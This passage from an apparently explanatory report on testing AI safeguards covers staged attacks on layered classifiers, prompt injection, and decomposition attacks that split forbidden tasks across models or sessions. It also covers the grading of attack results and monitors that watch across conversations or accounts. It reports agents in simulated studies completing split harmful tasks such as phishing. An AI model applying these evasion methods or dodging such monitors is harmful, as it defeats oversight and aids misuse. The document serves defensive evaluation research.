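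Ten of these 12 tests concern prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. This differs from misuse, in which the user wants forbidden help. The other two tests cover defences against misuse, and those defences did no better, with attacks succeeding 98% and 100% of the time.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. Automated attacks on one defence that relies on a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

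Tests that use automated attacks can also overstate robustness. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because it pits one method against the combined efforts of hundreds of people, but deployed models also face the combined efforts of many attackers.

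Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken by an attacker with a great deal of computing power. They did not measure how long it would take a novice. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, a defence reduces harm by causing that delay, so one that eventually fails may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are strong evidence against claiming that a defence is secure because a fixed list of attacks failed, but much weaker evidence about how much protection it gives in practice.

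#### Attacking the layers one at a time

Developers hope that combining safeguards will make up for the weakness of each. If three layers each independently let through 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from AISI and the research organization FAR.AI, tested a layered system on unambiguously harmful requests. One classifier checked requests to the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, and another checked its replies.

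The strongest fixed attack never got through the best version of the system, even with 40 tries at each request. McKenzie and colleagues then used a staged attack, working out how to get past each layer separately and combining the results, and succeeded on 71% of the requests. The independence calculation fails here because the attacker doesn't have to rely on one attack happening to work against every layer.

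The 40 failed tries also show the limits of the retry formula. Someone who extrapolated from them would have expected the next 40 to fail too. That might have been right for the same attack, but the estimate did not apply to an attack designed for the system.

The 71% result depended on the attacker knowing which layer had blocked a request, which a developer could hide. However, a version of the attack prepared entirely on a substitute system, with no access to the real one, still succeeded on 33% of requests. Practising on a substitute also leaves no record of failed attempts for the target's developer to find.

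McKenzie and colleagues favored the defender by setting the classifiers to refuse 15% of benign queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. But their system was otherwise weaker than a commercial one, with a fairly small target model, even smaller classifiers, and nobody monitoring or banning accounts. The 71% is a result for this system, and it would be a mistake to apply it to Claude or ChatGPT. More generally, a score of zero against fixed attacks gave very little indication of what a staged attack would do.

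### When success rates overstate the danger

All of these corrections raise the estimated risk. But an attack success rate depends on what the grader counts as a success, and some successes are harmless. In one of the tests that Nasr and colleagues repeated, the attacker succeeded by making the model print a fixed phrase. Cisco's prompts include requests for profanity. Such results show that someone got around a control, and they may reveal a weakness that matters elsewhere, but they aren't evidence that anyone obtained help with a weapon.

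Graders also make mistakes. Let *t* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The reported rate is then

*st* + *f*(1 − *t*).

If the true success rate is 2%, a grader that catches every success but wrongly flags 3% of failures will produce a measured rate of 4.9%, and about three in five of the reported successes will be false. Retrying makes this much worse, since each attempt is another chance for a grading error. With the same 3% error rate, independent across attempts, a model that never complies would appear to fail on 78% of tasks within 50 attempts, which is more than the 64% expected, without grading errors, for a model that complies 2% of the time.

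The errors may not be random either. Many graders are themselves AI models, and Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of the target's. This is especially likely when an automated attack uses the grader's score to choose its next attempt. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. McKenzie and colleagues relied on an automated judge but counted only answers with its highest harm score. Before grading, they also removed text aimed at the output classifier, in case that text skewed the judge's score too. Their 71% is therefore less likely to include answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful, though an automated judge can still score a confident wrong answer as correct.

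Grading errors alone probably don't explain the rise that Cisco measured for GPT-5.4. The grader can't have wrongly marked more than about 2.74% of failed single-turn attacks as successes, or Cisco would have reported a higher single-turn rate. If the grader made errors at that rate in the multi-turn test, the true multi-turn rate would still be about 23%. But long conversations may be harder to grade than single replies, so the error rate could be higher there. Experts could settle the matter by checking a random sample of the conversations, including some that the grader marked as failures.

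Graders can also miss real successes, so checking only the reported ones would not be enough. A grader that reads each reply separately is especially likely to miss a task split across queries.

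## Running a decomposition test across several models

In a decomposition test, the evaluator chooses tasks, measures how well each model does them alone, lets a simulated attacker split each task among the models, and grades what the attacker assembles. The grader has to look at the assembled result to catch a split task.

Choosing the tasks and the single-model runs is harder than calculating the cross-model gain from these results. A poor choice of either can make a large gain appear where there is none or hide a real one.

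### Selecting the tasks

A task can test whether splitting works only if the weaker model, which has few safeguards, can't complete it alone and the stronger model refuses it when asked directly. If the weaker model could complete the whole task, the attacker would gain nothing by sending parts of it to the stronger one. If the stronger model completed the task for anyone who asked, the attacker wouldn't need to split it.

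*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a way of generating questions that avoids both problems. The method is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) because the questions are also used to test monitors that link a user's requests. The weak model should do no better than random guessing on each question, the strong model should refuse it, and a strong model without refusals should be able to answer it.

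Many existing question sets fail at least one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused less than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Glukhov and colleagues used. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, most of the weak models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak.

To make BSD, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones and then applied three filters. They kept questions on which GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all gave the same answer, then those that Claude refused, then those that two weaker open models got wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter, 1,227 passed the second, and 50 biology questions remained at the end. (An appendix describes three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates, so either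 about 1% or a little less survived.) A separate set has 15 cyber questions.

The filters selected questions that test knowledge. Across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on the BSD biology questions correlated at 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. But the answer key consists only of answers that three models agreed on, and models can make the same mistake. Selecting questions that a weak model got wrong also understates its ability, because some of those errors were bad luck, so the evaluator should measure the weak model again after the selection.

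A gain on such questions applies only to tasks that are hard for the helper and that the target refuses. Testers can't use it to estimate how many harmful tasks meet both conditions.

### Defining the attacker

Jones and colleagues define the attacker as a function. The attacker has a pool of models *M*, and each model *m* in the pool returns an output *o* = *m*(*x*) for a prompt *x*. A success test *r* gives *r*(*o*) = 1 if the output is what the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. Before turn *n*, the attacker has a transcript of every earlier model, prompt and output,

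*τ* = {(*m*₁, *x*₁, *o*₁), …, (*m*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ₋₁, *o*ₙ₋₁)},

and uses it to choose the next prompt and the next model:

*a*(*M*, *τ*, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ).

The attacker wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 on some turn and loses after *N* turns without success. If *M* contains only one model, this is an ordinary test of that model, so an evaluator can define the baselines by shrinking *M* and changing nothing else.

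The definition must limit what the attacker can do without the models. Otherwise, someone who could already write the forbidden output could succeed by pasting it into a prompt and asking a model to copy it. Jones and colleagues suggest two cases in which the attacker depends on the models: either the attacker wants to automate the work and must fix one strategy in advance, or the task is beyond any human. Their experiments mainly concern automation.

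The attacker in this definition can also apply the success test. That is realistic for a program, which the attacker can run, but a novice with a laboratory protocol may be unable to tell whether it would work. An evaluator who lets the simulated attacker consult the grader after every attempt gives it knowledge that many real attackers lack.

### The vulnerable-code experiment

Jones and colleagues' clearest result comes from a task in which the attacker wants a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The data set has 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. In what they call manual decomposition, a person chose one way to split the work for all the cases. A capable model writes the ordinary program from a prompt that doesn't mention any flaw, and a weaker model then edits the flaw in.

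| Models used | Success rate | Explanation the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, one request | 2.0% | The helper could do the whole task |
| Llama 2 70B, both steps | 3.3% | Splitting helps even without a second model |
| Claude 3 Opus, one request | 0.0% | The target would do the whole task if asked |
| Claude 3 Opus, both steps | 0.0% | The target would do both steps if asked separately |
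| Claude 3 Opus, then Llama 2 70B | 42.7% | |

The pair succeeded in 128 of 300 cases (42.7%). Llama alone succeeded in six with one request and ten (3.3%) with two steps, and Claude alone succeeded in none. The cross-model gain over the best single-model result is therefore 42.7 − 3.3 = 39.4 percentage points. None of the four simpler explanations accounts for more than a small part of the pair's success. Jones and colleagues also checked why the models failed alone, and found that Claude nearly always refused, while most of the open models nearly always responded but often couldn't write the program.

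A less capable target might have done just as well as Opus. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 39.0% of cases when paired with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the family, and in 39.3% with the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. Losing Opus but keeping Haiku would have lowered an attacker's success rate by less than four percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The experiment also didn't include a second open model as the programmer. If one had worked nearly as well, stricter safeguards on Claude would have prevented very little.

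Besides the cross-model gain, a developer needs to know how much the pool's success rate falls when the evaluator removes the developer's model. The gain shows whether testing models one at a time misses something, and the drop shows how much the developer's model contributes.

Claude 3 Opus wrote both the problems and the flaws in these synthetic tasks, so the tasks may suit Claude's abilities better than a real attacker's would. All the models are now several generations old, so the 42.7% is not an estimate for current ones.

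### Automatic decomposition

Many tasks have no obvious way for a person to split them in advance. Jones and colleagues' automated method has the weak model do the splitting. The weak model proposes three harmless tasks related to the forbidden one, the capable model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the forbidden task.

The test covered 130 hacking tasks, each of which called for one Python script. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, succeeded on 10.8% of tasks with one request and on 8.5% when it also solved the related tasks itself. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on at most 1.5% alone. Together the two models succeeded on 21.5%, which is 10.7 points above Mixtral's best result alone. When the smaller Mistral 7B replaced Mixtral, adding Opus raised the success rate by only about three points.

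In another experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to lower readers' opinion of a politician. The pair again did better than either model alone, but GPT-4 simulated the readers, so this is weak evidence about persuading real people.

Brown and colleagues use a similar sequence, which they write as

*X* → {*X*ᵢ} → {*Y*ᵢ} → *Y*.

A weak model splits the forbidden task *X* into subquestions *X*ᵢ, the strong model under test answers them, and the weak model combines the answers *Y*ᵢ into a result *Y*. The weak model handles both the splitting and the combining because it represents an attacker who doesn't know the answer. If a strong unrestricted model wrote the subquestions, it could put its own knowledge into them, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute that knowledge to the model under test.

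The next table gives the share of the 50 biology questions that an attacker answered correctly with each target. In every attack, the attacker could call the target up to 12 times per question, and the helper was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
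| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Decomposition beat the best jailbreak only against GPT-5, which refused the most. Comparing one method with the best of four is slightly unfair to decomposition, but against most of these models an attacker would still have done as well or better with a jailbreak. Splitting a task seems to help attackers most when the developer has made direct attacks difficult.

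The better baseline for the 45.3% is Qwen working alone, not GPT-5's 1.3%. When Qwen wrote the subquestions, answered them and combined the answers, it got between 28% and 33% right, depending on the number of subquestions, so the gain is 12 to 18 points rather than 44. GPT-5's score is a poor baseline because the questions are multiple choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Someone who guessed among four options would score 25%, far more than someone who asked GPT-5 directly. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on the 45.3% alone is about 14 points if the questions are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar ones.

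Brown and colleagues also checked whether splitting is simply a better way to answer difficult questions. On WMDP questions, which the target answered willingly, splitting did worse than asking directly. This supports their view that splitting helps on BSD because it recovers knowledge the target would otherwise withhold. They also found that training a helper on a strong model's harmless outputs can make it better at drawing on such a model.

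The target models did not treat every subquestion as harmless. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, and the models refused or otherwise failed to answer the rest. The attacks therefore achieved their results with answers to fewer than half of the subquestions.

#### Why the gains were larger in biology

Brown and colleagues found smaller gains on their cyber questions, which they attribute partly to refusals being much less common there. An attacker has less to gain from splitting a question that the target will answer whole.

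That explains a smaller gain over asking the target directly. But Brown and colleagues define uplift as the attack's success rate minus the weak model's, so a target that refuses less should increase uplift by answering more of the parts. Something else probably contributed, possibly chance, because each of the 15 questions is worth almost seven percentage points.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest another reason. Many cyber questions in WMDP depend on a particular piece of code, and their helper often left the code out of its subquestions, so the target could only respond with a request for it. Many chemistry questions ask for a single fact and can't be usefully split. Their attack also did best in biology, and differences in difficulty, which they estimated from the helper's initial uncertainty, did not fully explain why.

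### Grading the assembled result

Jones and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it worked without further changes and contained the flaw. GPT-4 made both judgments. Having security experts label all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. Experts could have checked a few hundred outputs, which would have shown how often GPT-4 was wrong.

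Grading errors affect a gain differently from a single success rate. As before, let *s* be the share of real successes that the grader recognizes and *f* the share of failures it wrongly passes. If *t*₁ is the pair's true success rate and *t*₀ the best single model's, the measured gain is

[*st*₁ + *f*(1 − *t*₁)] − [*st*₀ + *f*(1 − *t*₀)] = (*s* − *f*)(*t*₁ − *t*₀).

If a grader passes 90% of successes and wrongly passes 3% of failures in both conditions, the measured gain would be 87% of the true gain. Errors that are equally common in both conditions therefore make the gain look smaller.

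The larger worry is that the grader may be more lenient toward one condition. A program by Claude may look more professional than one by Llama, so GPT-4 may be more likely to judge that it works or that the edit introduced the flaw. For leniency to explain the whole result, GPT-4 would have had to pass about 43% of the pair's failures but at most 3.3% of Llama's. Leniency could account for some of the 39-point difference, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for all of it.

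Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on images containing nudity by grading the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each had been made. DALL-E 3 produced an ordinary picture, and Stable Diffusion then edited it. In three groups of 100 prompts, the two models together succeeded on 14%, 30% and 54%, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the best single model in each group. The task is very different from weapons or hacking, but the higher success rate doesn't depend on an automated grader.

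#### Scoring information

Glukhov and colleagues' leakage measure, *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀), depends only on the helper's own probabilities, so they need no separate judge. They started from 744 WMDP questions, excluded those where the helper already gave one answer a probability near 1, and allowed six subquestions per remaining question.

The formula counts gains more heavily than losses. Suppose the target's replies raise the helper's probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.5 on one question and lower it from 0.5 to 0.05 on another. On average, the helper is no more likely to be right than before, but the average leakage is 0.52 (1.15 on the first question and −0.12 on the second, using natural logarithms). A developer who cares mainly about the worst disclosures may accept this, but the attacker doesn't know which question's replies were misleading.

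They also report how often an answer that was wrong before the attack was right afterwards. A helper that guessed again at random among four options would correct a quarter of its wrong answers, but change most of its right answers to wrong ones. An evaluator who uses either measure should also report plain accuracy before and after the attack.

One of Glukhov and colleagues' results is hard to interpret without another baseline. They applied unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, to a target model, and its score on WMDP fell from 66.0% to 37.5%. The attack worked about as well on this version as on the original. Unlearning may have removed the target's direct answers but not the simpler facts those answers depend on. The helper may also have improved just by working through subquestions, whichever model answered them. Glukhov and colleagues don't report a run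 in which the helper answered its own subquestions, as Qwen did in Brown and colleagues' work, so their results can't separate these explanations.

### Calculating the gain

If *R*(*M*) is the pool's success rate and *R*(*m*) is the rate of one model in it, the cross-model gain is

*G* = *R*(*M*) − max *R*(*m*),

where the maximum runs over the models in the pool and every model may use its best method, whether that is one request or several steps. The results for vulnerable code show how much the choice of helper matters.

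| Helper | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Mistral 7B with Opus is the most dangerous pair, but Mistral alone achieves about half of the pair's success rate. Pairing gives Llama 2 70B the largest gain because it is poor at the whole task but good at the last step. An evaluator who reports only the gain would make the Mistral pair look safer than the Llama pair, so the report should also include each pair's success rate.

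A difference is also more stable than a ratio when the baseline is small. In the summary published with their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jones and colleagues write that combinations of models sometimes do better by a factor of ten. For Llama 2 70B, the factor is 21 with one baseline and 13 with the other, because the second baseline has four more successes in 300 cases. The gain falls only from 40.7 to 39.4 percentage points.

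#### Equal numbers of attempts

The pool and the single model should have the same attacker budget. In the automated hacking experiment, the pair makes five model calls per task: one for the weak model to propose related tasks, three for the strong model to solve three of them, and one for the weak model to write the script. The one-request baseline makes one call. If Mixtral had five independent tries at 10.8% each, it would succeed on about 44% of tasks, twice the pair's rate. Real tries are less independent, and the attacker would need to recognize a working script, but the reported gain of 10.7 points could easily disappear under an equal budget.

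The vulnerable-code result is much sturdier. That pair makes two calls, and two tries at 2.0% give Llama at most about 4%.

#### Results for each task

The published averages also don't show how much a pool could achieve by using several strategies. Mixtral alone succeeded in 25.3% of the vulnerable-code cases, and Mixtral with Opus in 31.3%. An attacker who can recognize success would try Mixtral first and bring in Opus only if that failed. This attacker would succeed in 31.3% of cases if the pair succeeded wherever Mixtral did, and in 56.6% if the pair and Mixtral alone never succeeded on the same case. The gain over Mixtral alone could be anywhere from 6 to about 31 points, and narrowing that range would require results for each case.

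These records also let the evaluator calculate a better margin of error by counting the cases that only the pool completed and the cases that only the single model completed. The 300 cases come from 100 programming problems, so the calculation should treat the three cases from each problem as a group.

Jailbreaks complicate the choice of baseline. Brown and colleagues' best jailbreak of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 88.7% of questions, while decomposition succeeded on 79.3%. If the baseline for using Gemini alone includes jailbreaks, adding a helper model for decomposition gained nothing. Jones and colleagues accept that better jailbreaks might beat their combinations of models on some tasks, but argue that combinations would still work on a model that nobody could jailbreak. A test can show which method is currently easier, provided the evaluator puts real effort into both.

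### Tests with newer models

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports the closest test with recent models. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for agents, meaning models that can use tools and take actions. The agents work in a simulated company with databases, shared files and messaging, and the tasks range from stealing data to falsifying audit records. The selection rules resemble BSD's. Each task must be harmful as a whole, need several dependent steps, divide into parts that look harmless, and be too hard for a weak agent that does not refuse.

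Kothamasu and colleagues had GPT-4o split each task into parts, six on average. An agent then carried out the parts one at a time, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each. Changes to files and databases remained, so the work could accumulate even though the agent had no memory of earlier parts.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six agents including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
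| Full success, the same six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Full success, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Full success means the agent met every condition on a checklist. Fixed rules check about three quarters of the conditions, such as whether a certain row exists in a database, so this grading is more objective than a model's judgment of a piece of code. Where a model judged the conditions, it agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample.

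The fall in refusals is large and appears in every kind of task, so refusal training in mid-2026 evidently still depended heavily on the model seeing the whole request. Some of the fall comes from concealment, because GPT-4o was also told to disguise steps that would look harmful. Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the parts as harmless when shown each one separately. If those ratings were independent, around one task in six would contain at least one part that a classifier would flag.

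This test measures the gain from splitting tasks but not the gain from combining models, because a single agent carries out all the parts. The weak agent without refusals, an altered Llama 3.1 8B, completed none of the whole tasks, but Kothamasu and colleagues did not give it the split versions. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is a stronger candidate for a helper. It was among the six agents that completed at least 42.7% of the split tasks. No agent exceeded 68.3%, so using a closed model instead of GLM-5.3 for every part would have added at most about 26 percentage points. A mix of agents might do better than any single one if each part went to the agent that handles it best.

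A more capable model did not always help the attacker either. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read some of the records and attribute this to overthinking, but they ran the larger models only once.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper model separate from the target being tested. The helper, a Qwen2.5 model with its refusals removed, splits each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and later combines the target's answers. Only the target changes between tests. Four AI judges then compare the combined answers from two targets and choose the one that would help more with the harmful goal.

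In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger targets tended to produce more useful results. GPT-5.2 was competitive with the other strong models, although it partly refused 19.2% of the questions, the highest share of any target. Liao and colleagues conclude that a partial refusal can still give the helper something to use. Outright refusals, which DeepSeek's model returned for 11.1% of the questions, give the helper much less to use.

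Pairwise comparisons can rank the targets, but they don't measure a success rate. The better of two results may still be useless, and four judges built on the same kind of technology may all prefer the more fluent one. The comparisons also don't include the helper answering its own questions, so they can't be used to measure a cross-model gain.

Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better models to leak more. Let *R*\* be the risk that combined answers would be harmful if they came from an ideal model of the training data, and *R* the risk with the actual model. If Δ is the average divergence between the two models' answers and the attacker asks *k* questions, then

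|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

As a model comes to imitate its data more closely, Δ shrinks and *R* must approach *R*\*. If the data contain the scattered pieces of something harmful, the model inherits the risk. But the bound is informative only when Δ is tiny. With five questions, it exceeds 1 once Δ passes 0.4, and two risks can't differ by more than 1. Δ covers whole answers and adds up word by word, so it would usually exceed 0.4 for long answers, which makes the experiments better evidence than the theorem.

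### Signs of a faulty test

A gain near zero may mean that the helper could do the task alone. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with much stronger open models as helpers. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, though its score may have been raised because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key. This result isn't evidence that GPT-5's safeguards worked, because the attacker could do just as well without GPT-5. The evaluator should either use harder tasks or conclude that the target no longer adds much on these.

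Refusals by the helper cause the opposite error, an overstated gain. Llama 3.1 405B scored 34% alone and 71% with GPT-5, an apparent gain of 37 points. But its solo score was low partly because it refused some questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals with further training. Before calculating a gain, the evaluator should count the helper's refusals and, if there are many, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

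The decomposer may already know the answer if a strong model writes the subquestions, or if an expert adjusts the split for each task after seeing the solution. A simple check is to give the helper the subquestions without the target's replies. If it does nearly as well as it did with the replies, the knowledge was in the subquestions. Jones and colleagues' manual split carries little of this risk, because it used the same two steps for all 300 cases and the person who chose the steps didn't solve any of the cases.

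Finally, the target may answer every part without the attacker getting anything that works. In DecompBench, refusals accounted for at most 32% of each agent's failures on split tasks, and the rest were mistakes in carrying out the work. Glukhov and colleagues' helper sometimes just repeated the forbidden question. At other times, it sent questions about code that it hadn't included, which no filter would flag and no reply could usefully answer. An evaluator who counts accepted parts would record a question about missing code as a success for the attacker, and one who counts only finished tasks might credit the safeguards with stopping the attack. The evaluator should therefore record whether each failed task ended in a refusal, a wrong answer or parts that didn't fit. If the parts didn't fit, a more careful decomposer could often succeed against the same safeguards.

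## Testing monitors that look across requests and accounts

A filter that reads one request at a time cannot distinguish an attacker from a student if both ask for the same chapter on merger law in the same words. A safeguard needs evidence from outside the request to tell them apart.

A stateful monitor checks earlier requests for evidence that an attacker has split up a task. If its history covers one conversation, it can catch an attacker who asks for all the pieces in the same chat. If it covers a whole account, it can also catch an attacker who starts a new chat for each piece, though the pieces are now mixed with the account's other requests. A monitor that covers many accounts could in principle catch an attacker who uses several of them, but it has to find a few related requests in every customer's traffic without information about which ones come from the same person.

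### Monitors that read one conversation

DecomposedHarm, a data set that Chen and colleagues released in 2025, contains harmful tasks for AI agents, checked by people and already split into innocent-looking requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks from it, with a median of seven requests per harmful task. The language model Gemma 4 played the agent and simulated the results of its actions. Several monitors scored each conversation as it progressed, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of the benign conversations.

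With Gemma 4 also as the monitor, a version that read the whole conversation so far flagged 95.6% of harmful conversations, while a version that read only the agent's latest message flagged 78.4%. History added 17 percentage points, but the monitor caught most attacks without it, probably because the agent often does something recognizably harmful along the way. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back and mails them to an outside address. A more careful split would give a monitor without history less evidence of harm.

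Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They marked the stretch of each conversation from the agent's first harmful step to the act that completes the goal. The best monitor's first flag fell inside that stretch in only 49.5% of harmful conversations. Nearly all its other catches came earlier, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag stops the attack, but an honest user's conversation might look much the same at that point, so the monitor may be flagging some conversations because of their topic.

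Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to block the first reply that would complete what the attacker needs and allow everything before it. TurnGate reads the conversation, the new question and the reply the model is about to send. In principle, reading the reply helps because the same question can get a safe, general answer or a dangerous one that supplies the missing detail.

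Shen and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on conversations in which an automated attacker pursued 200 harmful goals in chemistry and 200 in cybersecurity, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. They paired these with 400 benign goals that use similar technical vocabulary, and ran every goal 20 times, which gave 16,000 conversations. They tested the monitor on goals left out of its training data.

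| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful conversations missed | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a standard filter | Questions and replies | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor using GPT-5.2 | Questions only | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| General monitor using GPT-5.2 | Questions and replies | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| TurnGate | Questions and replies | 17.7% | 16.6% |

TurnGate does much better than the other monitors, although it runs on a model with only four billion parameters. The general monitor reads the same material as TurnGate and blocks about as many benign conversations, but it misses more than four times as many attacks, so training must account for most of that difference. Shen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a trained monitor that reads only the questions, so it can't show how much reading the replies helps.

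TurnGate's training also transferred only partly from chemistry to cybersecurity. A version trained on chemistry alone missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%. When Shen and colleagues let the attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks, the attacker reached 26% of its goals within five attempts and nearly 68% within 25.

In both studies, the whole attack takes place in one conversation. If an attacker opened a new conversation for each piece, as Liao and colleagues' helper did, TurnGate would have only one question and its reply to check at a time.

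### A monitor that reads everyone's requests

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, considered a service that has no account data and receives everybody's requests in one mixed stream. Their monitor stores a numerical representation of each request, trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together even if they share no words. It blocks a new request that lands close to an earlier one. The monitor also uses a second representation, based on the literal meaning of the text, to find near-repeats of earlier requests and give them the earlier verdict, so that popular harmless questions don't keep triggering it.

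The data set has about 3.62 million requests, drawn from some 8,700 harmful goals and 250,600 benign goals, all split by the same models, and from 604,000 unrelated questions. TwinGate caught a little over three quarters of the harmful goals it had not seen in training, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. It typically intervened at the second or third piece of a split goal. Simulated attackers who adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time.

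These are good results for a monitor that has no information about who sent each request. But a goal counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one piece, and an attacker may get that piece on another try. The harmful goals also came from safety benchmarks and the benign ones from general collections of instructions, so TwinGate could do well partly by learning which subjects are dangerous. A harder test would measure how well it distinguishes an attacker from an honest user who wants the same piece.

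### Adding benign users who want the same pieces

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built that harder test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They assumed that an attacker can send each request under an identity that the service cannot connect to the others. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, had also worked on TwinGate.

The researchers filtered 491 invented cyber programming tasks. Two commercial models had to refuse the whole task, and a local model that does not refuse requests had to fail at it on its own. The protected service had to answer every part when each was asked separately, and the combined answers had to pass automatic tests. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, the main experiment used the 91 that had at least ten matched benign requests for every part.

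Those 91 tasks need 365 operations (separate pieces of working code), and 11,393 benign requests each ask for one of the same operations. A benign request counted as matched only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. This match is stricter than in TurnGate's data, where the benign conversations share vocabulary with the attacks but don't have to ask for the same help.

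Sun and colleagues compared ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a service could run, and one monitor given the exact operation each request is for. A monitor could block at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones, which came from a bank of 1.5 million. They set the thresholds on separate tasks. The next table gives some of the results when the attacker had one try at each part.

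| Policy | Attack success rate | Matched benign requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge that also gets task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Matching to a list of known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of operations, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

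The judge with the running summary was the best monitor that stayed within both caps, but it stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. TwinGate blocked nothing at its chosen threshold. The settings that blocked anything while staying within the 1% cap also blocked 43 to 63% of unrelated requests. TwinGate performed poorly partly because it had not been trained on these tasks and the version in the main comparison truncated long requests.

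The 1% limit is arguably severe, since TurnGate blocked 16.6% of its benign conversations. Sun and colleagues also tested monitors on 11 further groups of tasks that none had trained on, choosing the best threshold in hindsight. Attackers still succeeded 60% of the time when 10% of matched benign requests were blocked, and stopping every attack meant blocking 65% of those requests.

Five of the eight monitors could recognize requests for a needed operation, scoring them above unrelated requests 97 to 99% of the time. But all eight did about as well as chance at telling an attacker's request from a matched benign one. Some had at first seemed to do far better because every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters and the attack requests did not. The advantage disappeared when Sun and colleagues deleted that opening. In the main experiment, they also rotated which request for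 an operation was assigned to the attacker, so that the wording could not reveal which request was the attacker's.

Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters, and in most of the matched requests the opening also pushed the actual question past that point. These monitors' scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a better-built judge could do. Sun and colleagues' theoretical argument is more useful for that, because it assumes a monitor that reads perfectly.

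### The order book and the three customers

Suppose three names appear in the research office's order book this week. The first orders the chapter on the company's debts, the second the chapter on its rivals and the third the chapter on merger law. They may be three students or one customer using three names. The order book would be identical in both cases, so a bookkeeper who relies only on it must treat them the same way. If the office fills the orders, it either helps three students or gives one customer most of the report.

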